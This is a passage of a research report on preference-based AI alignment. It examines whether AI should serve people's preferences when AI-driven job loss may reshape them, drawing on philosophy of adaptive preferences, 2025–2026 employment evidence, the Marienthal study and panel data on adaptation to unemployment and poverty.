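# Which preferences should AI serve when its economic effects change what people want?

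## How AI can change what people want by changing their economic circumstances

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system do what the people it serves want, or what is good for them. Developers often treat these two aims as one. They ask people which of two chatbot answers is better, train the system to produce more of the kind people chose, and regard the result as serving its users. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this reliance on human preferences as the dominant practice in the field.

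Designing AI to do what people want works best if their wants stay the same. But AI also changes people's jobs, incomes and social norms, and people who live differently may come to want different things. An AI that tries to satisfy people's wants may therefore also change them. Someone who wants a great deal and has little can become satisfied by getting more or by wanting less, and a count of satisfied wants would be the same in both cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list a version of this problem among the limits of preference-based alignment, noting that it is unclear what it means to align an AI with a person whose preferences change.

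### Preferences, wellbeing and three views of what counts

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or state of affairs above another, whether or not the person ever acts on it. A tenant who would rather live alone but can only afford a shared flat still prefers living alone. Economists often infer preferences from choices, but this tenant's choice of flat doesn't show that preference. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, separates revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and well informed.

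Researchers who study how well people's lives are going mostly measure life satisfaction or affective wellbeing. Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Affective wellbeing is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. The parent of a newborn might rate their life at nine but feel worn out for most of the day. Neither measure is a preference, so someone who rates their life at eight may still badly want a different job.

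Three views compete over what an AI should go by:

- On the actual-preference view, a person is better off the more the world satisfies the preferences they really have. An AI that accepts this view helps people get what they now want.
- On the informed-preference view, what counts is what a person would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well. The AI may then have grounds to look past what the person asks for.
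- On the capability view, people's situations should be judged by their capabilities and not by their satisfaction. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as to be healthy, to learn or to take part in public life.

The first view has a long history in economics, where, as Li notes, economists often use preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare. Critics reply that people can base their preferences on bad information or adapt them to a narrow set of options. Philosophers call the latter adaptive preferences, and the three views differ most on how to treat them.

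### Two routes from AI to people's wants

AI can directly change what someone wants. A chatbot can persuade its user to buy something, or a recommendation system can show a viewer so much of one kind of video that the viewer acquires a taste for it. Ruan (2026) refers to this kind of influence in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* when warning that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, strengthen or narrow. In these cases the person interacts with the system, and there is usually a record of the interaction.

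AI can also change what people want through the economy, by altering which jobs exist, what they pay, what things cost and what people expect of each other. Suppose an accounting firm starts using AI for routine bookkeeping and takes on two trainees a year instead of five. A graduate it turns down finds work in a warehouse, moves back in with her parents, and three years later has stopped thinking about accountancy. Prices could have a similar effect if cheap AI-made entertainment draws people into habits they would not otherwise have formed. So could the norm to work, the social expectation that an able adult should have a job, if it weakens in a town where many people have none. Nobody in these examples has to intend to change what people want, and the accounting firm was only deciding how many trainees to hire.

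This second route is much harder to trace. A researcher can test whether a chatbot changes its users' minds by randomly assigning some people to talk to it and others not to, then comparing the two groups, but no one can run that experiment on a national economy. The effects also reach people who never use AI, and the assistant that helps the graduate may be unrelated to the software that does the bookkeeping. Each step also has other possible causes. For example, the firm might have hired fewer people anyway because interest rates rose.

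The last link, from changed circumstances to changed preferences, is the hardest to observe. People whose incomes fall buy less, but they may want the same things as before and be unable to pay for them. Their preferences have changed only if they would still turn down the old option once they had the money again. Shopping records and job applications cannot show this, and surveys show it only in part, because people may find it painful to keep telling an interviewer that they want something they have given up on getting.

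### How far AI had affected employment by late 2026

Even the first link, from AI to jobs, is in dispute. The US labour market as a whole did not look like one undergoing mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. However, the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of more than 90,000 (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Employers announced 41 per cent fewer job cuts from January to November than in the same months of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

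Companies announced 75,321 job cuts in November and attributed 28 per cent of them to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Such attributions deserve some suspicion. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a mid-2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that some of the companies that blame AI seem to be freeing up cash to invest in it, or shedding staff they over-hired during the pandemic. The review also reports that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, measured by how many of their tasks it could do, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were driving the rise, one would expect the larger increase among the most exposed workers.

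The clearest sign of trouble is the number of jobs that were never created. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million expected if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the shortfall came mostly from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

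The researchers doubt that AI explains the whole gap, and name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) includes a February estimate of 2.3 million missing jobs in office-based sectors, based on extending the hiring patterns of 2010 to 2019. Such an estimate depends on the trend chosen for comparison, and it cannot by itself show why employment departed from that trend.

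Danish data come closer to isolating AI's effect because they combine monthly payroll records with a list of which firms adopted AI and when. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with the path each firm was already on. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11 per cent further behind their paths than non-adopters had. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, and wages did not respond. The effect was too small to detect in Denmark as a whole. Industries with high exposure to AI did lose jobs, but the study attributes only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI, so most of it has some other source.

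If AI harms workers by reducing hiring, the harm should fall mainly on the young, and several studies find that it does. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while employment among experienced workers held steady. SIEPR cautions that hiring in these occupations began to weaken in 2022, when AI systems could do little, and that once Brynjolfsson and his colleagues added further controls, the decline was not notable until 2024. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues likewise report that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

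Two American papers from September 2026 report results that seem to conflict but can both be right. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The results can differ because the Census paper singles out the most exposed graduates, and because part of their loss in earnings comes from moving into lower-paying sectors, where they have jobs and so don't count as unemployed.

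Fairlie and Wu also tried a broader measure of unemployment that includes people who say they want a job but are not counted in the official rate. By this measure, the rate for recent graduates was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. Neither measure counts jobless people who have stopped wanting a job. If long spells without work did lead people to stop wanting it, unemployment would look lower.

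### Maria and Tom

Later sections test each of the three views on two invented cases, Maria and Tom, who both lose work they already had. Their cases are more extreme than the typical experience of late 2026, as the evidence points mostly to people who were never hired. The report uses job loss because someone who loses a career has earlier preferences to compare with the later ones. Someone who never got started may have formed their preferences within the narrower set of options, which makes any influence even harder to detect.

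Maria is a translator. AI systems take over her work and her income halves. Two years later she lives in a shared flat and no longer wants skilled work, travel or a home of her own. When people ask, she says she is content. No one persuaded her to want less, and no one gained from the change.

Maria's AI assistant could help her return to skilled work, for example by finding a course, pointing out openings and encouraging her when she hesitates. Or it could make her current life more comfortable by stretching her budget, smoothing over quarrels in the flat and finding cheap things to do at the weekend. Her current preferences favour the comfortable option, but those she had two years ago favour returning to skilled work, and she might or might not regain them if she saw a realistic way back.

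Maria loses money and work at the same time, so it is hard to say which loss should trouble anyone. Policymakers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, argues in an essay that governments should put full employment first and not rely on cash payments to make up for lost jobs. Whether he is right depends partly on what a job provides besides pay, which Ruan says includes identity, social connection and status. Tom's case lets us consider the loss of work separately from money.

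Tom is an engineer. AI systems take over his work too, but payments replace his income in full, so he can afford everything he could before. His case has two versions that differ only in what he wants. In the first, Tom still wants to be needed. He wants other people to depend on something he can do, and they no longer do. In the second, he used to want this but has stopped.

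## What makes a preference adaptive

Maria no longer wants skilled work or a home of her own, and in the second version of his case Tom no longer wants to be needed. If their wants changed because their options narrowed, both now have adaptive preferences. Everyone has adaptive preferences in this broad sense. As Begon (2015) points out in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, everyone's wants depend partly on what they can reasonably expect to get and what they think they can do. Most of this adjustment is harmless. For example, a clerk who never thinks of owning a yacht is not harmed by being unable to afford one.

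It is hard to say which adjustments should make us doubt that a contented person is doing well. Some philosophers look at how the person came to have the preference, while others look at what the preference is for.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, brought the term "adaptive preference" into philosophy with *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from a fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster used the fable against utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfied wants. If someone kept the grapes from the fox, these utilitarians would count no loss, because the fox thought the grapes were sour. But he thought so only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

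Elster calls a preference adaptive when an unconscious causal process lowers a person's opinion of something because it is out of reach. In the fable, the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Their taste plays no part in his change of mind, and he doesn't notice why it happened.

People can also reshape their wants on purpose. A runner whose knees give out might decide to take up swimming, go every morning for a month and end up preferring it. Elster calls this character planning and has no objection to it. Yet the runner and the fox both finish by wanting what they can have, so Elster needs to explain why only the fox has gone wrong. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that none of his explanations works:

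- Elster describes the fox's change as purely causal, but the runner's change has causes too.
- He describes it as unconscious, but people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody distrusts the wish for dinner.
- He suggests that in character planning people bring their wants into line with their views about what they ought to want. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife believes she should be obedient and unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her belief in obedience may itself be a response to how little her society offers independent women.

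Colburn's own answer is that the fox is under a covert influence, one that could not explain his preference if he knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. In the interval people want ice cream and assume it is for the taste. If the manager tells them about the frames, some will find their own reasons for wanting ice cream and others will regard the craving as not really theirs. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold.

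The fox is in the same position as the audience, because he can't keep believing the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because he can't reach them. The runner, though, can say "I swim because my knees are bad" and keep swimming. Colburn thinks covert influence is bad because it undermines autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision.

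### People who accept deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum came to the subject through the study of poverty. Begon recounts one of Sen's examples, in which Indian widows and widowers reported on their health in 1944, after the Bengal famine. The widows had higher rates of malnutrition and related illness, but only 2.5 per cent described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. A health service that relied on people's own assessments would have treated the men first.

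In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma didn't complain, because she knew that this was how things were and would be. She also accepted an unfair division of money in her family. But she firmly defended her bodily integrity, so she had not stopped caring about herself in general. Unlike the fox, she may never have wanted equal pay. Someone who has always had few options can form an adaptive preference without giving up an earlier one.

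Nussbaum objects to what Jayamma accepts much more than to how Jayamma came to accept it. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences, including some that women have about their own lives, are bad bases for social policy. Her example is a set of educational videos that SEWA, an organisation of self-employed Indian women, made to show women that they had more options than they thought. Many people would say that the videos corrected the viewers' preferences, but nobody would say so if the videos had taught women to stay indoors all day. Nussbaum concludes that approving of the videos depends on a view about what is worth wanting, such as self-respect and a degree of economic independence. However, Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of what an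 adaptive preference is.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development and women's empowerment, does give one. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. The person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

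Khader deliberately keeps the idea of basic flourishing vague and minimal, and expects aid workers to settle the details with the people they want to help. She rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences must be irrational or unconscious, or involve thinking less of what is out of reach. She thinks people in bad conditions often choose reasonably among the options they have.

Elster and Khader can therefore disagree about the same person. Suppose a widow in a poor village decides that her children should eat first. To make this bearable, she deliberately trains herself to want only one small meal a day, and eventually succeeds. Her preference is not adaptive on Elster's definition, because she planned the change and can explain it. It is adaptive on Khader's, because one small meal is too little to live well on, she formed the preference in hardship, and she would probably give it up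 if there were enough food for everyone. The fox's preference is adaptive on Elster's definition, because he fooled himself, but not on Khader's, because a fox can flourish without grapes.

Begon offers a way to keep what is right in both approaches by separating whether a preference is a bad guide to a person's interests from whether it is a bad guide to what they are entitled to. The widow's small appetite may serve her interests well, since she loves her children and may need them to look after her in old age. It would still be a bad reason for a relief agency to send her less food. The agency can disregard her preference when it decides what she is owed, without calling her irrational.

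### Changes that only look like adaptation

Someone who once wanted to be a translator and no longer applies for translation jobs may have learned something rather than adapted. If she translated for a year and found that she hated working alone, her experience of the job changed her mind, and she would turn it down even if translation jobs were plentiful.

She may instead have changed her belief about how to achieve the same basic aims. She still wants secure, interesting work but now thinks that translation is no longer secure. This can be hard to tell apart from sour grapes, because the fox also acquires a new belief. The difference is that she based her belief on job listings, whereas the fox decided the grapes were sour without tasting them.

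She may also still prefer translating but pack boxes because the rent is due. That is a tactical choice among bad options, and her ranking of the two jobs has not changed. Khader thinks outsiders often mistake such choices for preferences. Her example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because refusing could cost her his income and her physical safety. The woman values her health, but her circumstances force her to trade it against other things she needs. Jayamma's silence at the kiln could have been tactical too, if she wanted equal pay and saw no point in asking for it. Khader also warns against assuming that people are deprived just because their culture has a different idea of a good life.

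Finally, people grow out of wishes. Nussbaum's example, in Begon's account, is the child who dreams of being the best opera singer or basketball player in the world. Most such children adjust to the fact that they never will be, often without noticing, and Nussbaum thinks this is usually good. The example is a problem for Elster because the adjustment can be unconscious and can happen precisely because the goal is out of reach. If nobody thinks the adult's more modest ambitions are suspect, then whether a preference is suspect must depend on more than how it formed.

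Defining adaptive preferences by their content alone is also problematic. Begon compares a person who joins a religious order and wants few material comforts with a woman in a patriarchal society who wants equally few. Their preferences have the same content, but the first person knew about other ways of living and could have chosen one. Begon therefore considers whether people had important opportunities when they formed their preferences, and does not require them to value those opportunities.

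### The argument from adaptation

Critics of satisfaction as a measure of wellbeing use adaptive preferences in a short argument:

1. Some preferences are products of deprivation.
2. Satisfying such preferences does not show that a person's life goes well.
3. So the satisfaction of a person's preferences is not a sufficient measure of how well their life goes.

The conclusion is modest. Satisfied preferences may still matter a great deal, and nothing in the argument gives anyone permission to override them.

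#### Do some preferences come from deprivation?

The example of the Indian widows seems to show that people do come to want less. It isn't conclusive, because the widows were asked to rate their health, which doesn't tell us what they wanted. Some may have badly wanted to be well but thought it improper to complain. To judge how often people actually come to want less, we need the evidence on unemployment and poverty.

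The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises a different problem, which is how to tell whether a situation counts as deprivation. Many physically disabled people say that they value being disabled, and sceptics dismiss this as adaptation to limited options. According to Campbell and Stramondo's review of her book *The Minority Body* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Barnes makes three replies. The same reasoning would discredit men who are content with their lives, since men cannot become pregnant or give birth. It also assumes that disability makes life worse, which is what the two sides disagree about. And people who dismiss a speaker because she belongs to a stigmatised group do her an injustice.

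Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, is sympathetic to Barnes but doubts that sceptics must apply their reasoning to everyone. They can apply it only to situations they already think are bad, and they do not think it is bad to be gay or female. The remaining question is whether disability is bad. Campbell and Stramondo observe that Barnes's complaint applies to both sides of that question, because someone who treats disabled people's contentment as free of adaptation also seems to be assuming an answer.

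Marsh asks what a person is in a position to know. A woman who has been deaf from birth knows whether she likes her life, but she is less able to judge whether she would have been happier with hearing, because she has never had it. If she had once been able to hear, her comparison would deserve much more trust. By the same reasoning, Maria deserves more trust than someone who never had skilled work, because she has lived both with and without it. But she now compares the two lives using her new preferences, and she might have judged them differently two years ago.

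Marsh also thinks doubts about adaptation should apply to everyone. If human psychology makes disabled people too positive about their lives, it probably does the same to other people. A critic who discounts Maria's contentment in her shared flat should therefore ask how much of her earlier contentment came from getting used to deadlines and long hours.

Barnes's objection does not undermine the widows' case, because a doctor can detect malnutrition without asking the patient how she feels about it. It does rule out inferring that someone is deprived merely because she is content with fewer options. A critic needs separate evidence that losing those options made her life worse.

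#### Can satisfying an adaptive preference still be good for someone?

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks an adaptive preference is often rational and worth pursuing, provided the person would endorse it on reflection. In Bruckner (2011), *Colburn on Covert Influences*, he adds that the person should reflect both on what the preference is for and on how they came to have it. They need not have actually done this. For example, a retired dancer may have drifted into gardening without ever deciding to. If she thought about it, she might be glad of both the gardening and the way she came to it.

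Bruckner also argues that Colburn fails to show anything wrong with covert influence as such. He distinguishes the cause of a preference from the reasons that justify it. The hidden frames may have caused a viewer to want ice cream, but if she likes ice cream, she has a good reason to buy some. Colburn can agree about a viewer who learns of the frames and still wants the ice cream, because by then she has reasons of her own. But if she never finds out, Colburn thinks her autonomy has already suffered, while on Bruckner's approach nothing is wrong unless she would reject the preference if she knew.

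Bruckner's position seems more plausible for someone who has lost a career. Many good things in life began with influences people never noticed, and it would be strange to count them all as defects. But his test has a serious weakness, because adaptation can also shape the standards people use when they reflect on their preferences. Friedman's obedient wife would probably endorse her willingness to wash the dishes, and she might also approve of the upbringing that taught her obedience. A widow who goes hungry because she sincerely believes that women should eat last could also pass the test.

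Bruckner's defence therefore narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it. Satisfying some adaptive preferences may well be part of a good life, so critics can't treat adaptation as proof that something has gone wrong. But they need only some cases where a person's preferences are satisfied and their life still goes badly, and the hungry widow appears to be one. A defender of the actual-preference view could insist that the widow lacks nothing if she truly wants no more food, but that is hard to believe about malnutrition, and much easier to believe about Maria's shared flat.

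#### Does adaptation explain what is wrong?

Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that when an adaptive preference is a problem, something other than the adaptation explains why. Suppose one woman has learned to want only one small meal a day because she is poor, and another has always wanted that little for reasons unrelated to poverty. They are equally malnourished. If both are badly off, malnutrition explains why, and how they came to want so little seems irrelevant.

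Eftekhari's *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) defends the older idea that at least some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive mistake, which is changing the meaning of the reasons behind a preference. The fox might go on saying that he likes sweet grapes while quietly raising the standard for what counts as sweet. Maria could do something similar if "a proper home" used to mean a place of her own and now means any room with a door that locks. This account fits some cases of self-deception well, but it does not fit the widow who trained her appetite and knows she did.

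Dorsey's account of what makes such lives bad is persuasive, and it leaves the argument from adaptation intact. If malnutrition is bad for people whether or not they adapted to it, then satisfied preferences can fail to show that a life goes well even where nobody has adapted. But the critics now have to say what does make a life go well, which they can't do just by citing the fox.

Adaptation also still matters because it weakens contentment as evidence. If a person would have become content with almost any outcome, their contentment is weak evidence that their actual outcome was good. This is true even if adapting did them no harm or helped them cope.

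### Classifying Maria and Tom

Maria's case doesn't specify how she came to want less, and some definitions of an adaptive preference depend on this. In one version, she tells friends that translation was always dull and travel is overrated, and she believes this only because she can no longer have either. In another, her old wishes faded without her noticing, and when a friend suggests that money was the reason, she agrees and finds that she doesn't mind. In a third, she decided after a bad winter to stop wanting things she couldn't afford.

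| Case | Adaptive for Elster? | Covert influence for Colburn? | Adaptive for Khader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria talks herself out of her old wishes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Maria's wishes fade, and she accepts the reason once she sees it | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Maria decides to want less | No | No | Probably not |
| Tom still wants to be needed | No | No | No |
| Tom has stopped wanting to be needed | Depends how he stopped | Depends how he stopped | Only if basic flourishing includes being needed |

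Maria has the same flat and the same income in every version, so an observer could tell the versions apart only by asking about her reasons. Bruckner would not object to the preferences of the Maria who understands why her wishes faded and accepts it. He could also accept those of the Maria who decided to want less, provided she would still endorse that decision. The Maria who thinks travel is overrated might or might not endorse her preferences once she understood where they came from.

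Khader's definition probably excludes all three because the standard it sets is only basic flourishing. Maria has a place to live and an income, and a modest life is compatible with that standard. The answer would change if her halved income no longer covered medicine or decent food. The definition suits the development work Khader had in mind, but it can leave out a person who loses a great deal and still has enough. Nussbaum's approach might include more of them, depending on whether Maria has lost the economic independence that Nussbaum values or only a particular career.

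Begon's test gives no clear answer for Maria. Under the test, a preference is suspect if someone formed it while lacking an important opportunity. If skilled work counts as one, Maria lacked it when her wishes changed. But Begon's reason for suspicion is that such people have no experience of what they reject, and Maria did skilled work for years. The test suits people who never had the opportunity, such as graduates who never get a first job, better than people who lost it.

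In the version where Tom still wants to be needed, his preference is frustrated but has not adapted on anyone's definition, and a measure of satisfied preferences would register his loss. In the version where he has stopped wanting to be needed, he has lost the same thing, but the measure would show no unmet wish. Elster and Colburn would both see a problem if he had persuaded himself that being needed was a burden, but not if he had deliberately built a life around other things.

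Khader's definition is harder to apply to this second Tom, because he is not short of money. His preference is adaptive in her sense only if people need to be of use to others to flourish at a basic level, and his life without work does not meet that need. Her minimal account leaves this open.

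## Whether people become content with unemployment and poverty

The argument from adaptation needs real people whose wants shrink under deprivation and who end up satisfied. Maria fits that description by design, so her case tells us nothing about how often it happens. Researchers have looked for people like her since the 1930s. Their results are hard to compare, because "getting used to" unemployment or poverty can mean three different things:

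- Maria's wants might shrink. She once wanted a home of her own and now doesn't. To detect this, a researcher would have to ask what she wants both before and after she loses her work.
- Her feelings might recover. She still wants the home but no longer lies awake over it. A researcher could detect this by asking about her mood every few months.
- She might apply a lower standard when she answers a survey. She rates her life at five just after losing her work and at seven two years later, though she feels no better, because she now compares herself with her flatmates and no longer with other translators. To detect this, a researcher could ask her each time to rate the life of the same imaginary stranger. If the stranger's score rises too, Maria's standard has probably dropped.

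A rising life satisfaction score could come from any of these. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, point out that people may take time to revise how they use the scale after a setback. Their scores would then recover even if their feelings did not.

Maria wants little and also says she is content. A study that finds only one of these doesn't show that people like her exist, because people can give up on something and stay miserable about it.

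### Marienthal after the factory closed

The classic evidence that wants shrink comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people that lost its textile factory in 1929. A team of psychologists from Vienna began studying it in late 1931. One of them lived there for six weeks, while others handed out clothes, taught sewing and ran a free clinic to give the villagers a reason to talk to them. The team opened a file on each of the 478 families and collected time sheets, meal records, school essays and 62 life histories. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published the results in 1933 as *Marienthal*.

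The researchers sorted one hundred families into four groups by their attitude to unemployment. These were the families who most urgently needed help, so the researchers made a separate estimate for the whole village. They also compared the groups' incomes per "consumer unit", in which a child counts for less than an adult.

| Attitude | Among the 100 neediest families | Estimate for the whole village | Average monthly income per consumer unit |
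|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 16 | 23% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned | 48 | 70% | 30 schillings |
| In despair | 11 | about 2% | 25 schillings |
| Apathetic | 25 | about 5% | 19 schillings |

The resigned families are the ones that resemble Maria. They had no plans or hopes and had cut their needs to little more than the bare necessities, but they kept the house in order, looked after their children and seemed to feel fairly well. One such family gave up its newspaper, its radio and the father's trips to Vienna, and thought it could get along that way too.

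The researchers had little political reason to exaggerate this resignation. According to *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2021), they shared the Austro-Marxist aim of forming a model working class, which their findings undermined.

Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, had already offered the explanation that people's wants shrank along with their incomes, so they did not feel the full force of their poverty. But he thought wants could shrink only so far, and that people would collapse physically and mentally if their incomes kept falling after that. He therefore regarded resignation as temporary. He also gave a much gloomier count than the book, with 14 per cent of the population unbroken, 47 per cent resigned and 39 per cent broken. These figures are close to the book's figures for the hundred neediest families, so he may have treated those families as typical of the village.

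Some of the evidence that people in poverty come to want less is weaker than it looks. The team priced the Christmas presents that schoolchildren wished for, and the average was 12 schillings in Marienthal and 36 in the surrounding villages. Yet almost a third of the Marienthal children put their wishes in the conditional, often after mentioning that their parents were out of work. One eleven-year-old boy still wanted presents he had stopped expecting, writing that if his parents had any money he would have liked a violin, a suit, paints, a book, ice skates and a coat.

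The women of Marienthal still wanted their jobs. Many had done housework late into the night when they worked at the factory, but nearly all the women said they wished they could go back, often adding that money wasn't the only reason. One said that going back would be the happiest day of her life. So the villagers reduced their spending, plans and expectations, but only partly reduced their wants.

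The researchers also arrived after the factory had closed, so they could not compare what people wanted with what they had wanted before. Some of the resigned had never asked for much. One mechanic had envied his brother's emigration from a young age but had never gone abroad himself. A more ambitious man, who had worked his way up to an office job in the factory, sent 130 applications in his first year of unemployment, got no answers and fell into despair. The book reports that sudden collapses like his usually happened to men with high expectations, which suggests that someone with Maria's career might have been more likely to despair than to settle. Sixty people, most of them under forty, had also emigrated since 1930, and those who stayed were probably more willing to put up with conditions in the village.

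### Whether mood and life satisfaction recover

Studies that interview the same people several times can show whether their wellbeing recovers during unemployment. For *Adapting to the unemployed role*, Warr and Jackson (1987) interviewed a group of British men for the third time after they had been continuously unemployed for an average of 25 months. The men's affective wellbeing had improved slightly since the previous interview. It improved more among men who had earlier said they were less committed to having a job, men who had more contact with people outside their immediate family, and the youngest and oldest men. The improvement did not measurably depend on how much money the men had available.

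These men felt better than at the previous interview, but not necessarily as good as when they were working. The men who improved most had been less committed to work beforehand, so the result does not show that anyone's wants shrank or that these men were milder versions of Maria. Warr and Jackson did think that changes in what the men aspired to probably helped explain the improvement, and they wanted further research to separate "healthy" from "unhealthy" gains in wellbeing. A mood score may not distinguish a man who feels better because he has made new friends from one who feels better because he has stopped hoping.

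Larger studies of life satisfaction find less recovery. In *Lags And Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used twenty waves of a German survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. Their results were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but they found little evidence that men adapt to unemployment. A layoff may be easier to adapt to than unemployment because many laid-off people soon find another job. Among people still unemployed, satisfaction did not depend on how long they had been out of work.

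The same German survey allows a direct test of Sen's worry that poor people learn to be satisfied with little. In a 2016 study, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi used data on almost 54,000 people from 1985 to 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median. They compared each person's life satisfaction before first becoming poor with their satisfaction during that spell of poverty.

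Across 8,115 spells of poverty, the loss of satisfaction was about 0.2 to 0.3 points on the 0–10 scale, whether people had been poor for a few months or several years. If they had got used to being poor, the loss should have become smaller over time. The one clear exception was women who had been poor for at least five years, whose loss was smaller. That result came from women who were 60 or older when they became poor, and some of them may have been recovering from the death of a husband.

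If people sank deeper into poverty over time, the growing hardship could hide their adaptation, but the pattern stayed the same when Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi accounted for the depth of poverty. The pattern could also be misleading if the people who adapted best escaped poverty soonest, leaving the unhappiest behind. The researchers again found no adaptation when they dropped the shorter spells of poverty, but this check is only partial because nobody can observe how those who escaped would have felt if they had stayed poor.

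One group, people who became poor and unemployed at the same time, did seem to adapt. They lost more satisfaction at first, then regained much of it while still poor. The researchers think this is probably because many of them found work again, even though their household income stayed below the poverty line. If so, their circumstances improved, and they shouldn't be counted as having adapted to unemployment.

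Maria might still be above the poverty line after her income halves. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi also studied people whose income fell without making them poor. These people lost about half as much satisfaction as those who fell into poverty, and they too showed no sign of adapting while their income remained below its old level. An earlier analysis of the same survey, by Di Tella and colleagues, found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years. But it pooled rises and falls, and people may get used to a rise more easily than to a loss.

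### How far these findings conflict

The British men's mood improved slightly, while poor Germans did not become more satisfied with their lives. Both results can be right, because someone can feel less anxious and still think his life has gone badly. The "relative well-being" of the resigned families in Marienthal was the researchers' own impression, formed in a village where other families were in despair. The resigned parents might have given very low scores if the team had asked them to rate their lives from 0 to 10.

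The German results are also some evidence that long-term poverty didn't lower the standard by which people judged their lives. If it had, their scores should have risen, other things being equal. People could have felt steadily worse while their standards fell, but the two changes would have had to cancel out almost exactly, year after year.

Still, an average that stays flat leaves room for several kinds of contentment:

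- A minority may adapt completely while others get worse.
- People may adapt within weeks of becoming poor. The survey takes place once a year, so a quick adjustment would look like a small initial loss.
- People who were already poor when they joined the survey may have adapted long before. The researchers had to leave them out because they could not tell when their poverty began. People in Jayamma's position would be among them.

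The initial loss in life satisfaction was also small. The survey average was close to seven, and a person who rated their life at seven before becoming poor would, on average, still rate it above six and a half. Many people in poverty may therefore be fairly satisfied, but there is little sign that they become more satisfied over time.

How people respond to unemployment may also depend on whether their neighbours have work. Everyone in Marienthal lost the same employer, and Jahoda and colleagues warned that where only some people lose their jobs, despair might set in at higher incomes, because people compare themselves with others. A later study by Clark found that unemployment hurts people less when more of those around them are also unemployed. If one translator lost her job to AI in a town where everyone else was working, the German averages would probably predict her feelings better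 than Marienthal would. If most of the town's offices closed, more people might become resigned, much as people in Marienthal did.

### Whether people stop wanting meaningful work

Satisfaction scores cannot show whether unemployed people still want to work, so some researchers ask about that separately. *Out of Work, Out of Spirit?* (Mlynek, Mühlböck and Steiber, 2025) uses interviews with 1,215 people aged 18 to 28 who had just registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. About half gave a second interview roughly a year later. Both times, interviewers asked how important it was for a job to be interesting, teach new things and allow personal development. The researchers compared these answers with how important people considered income, job security and career prospects.

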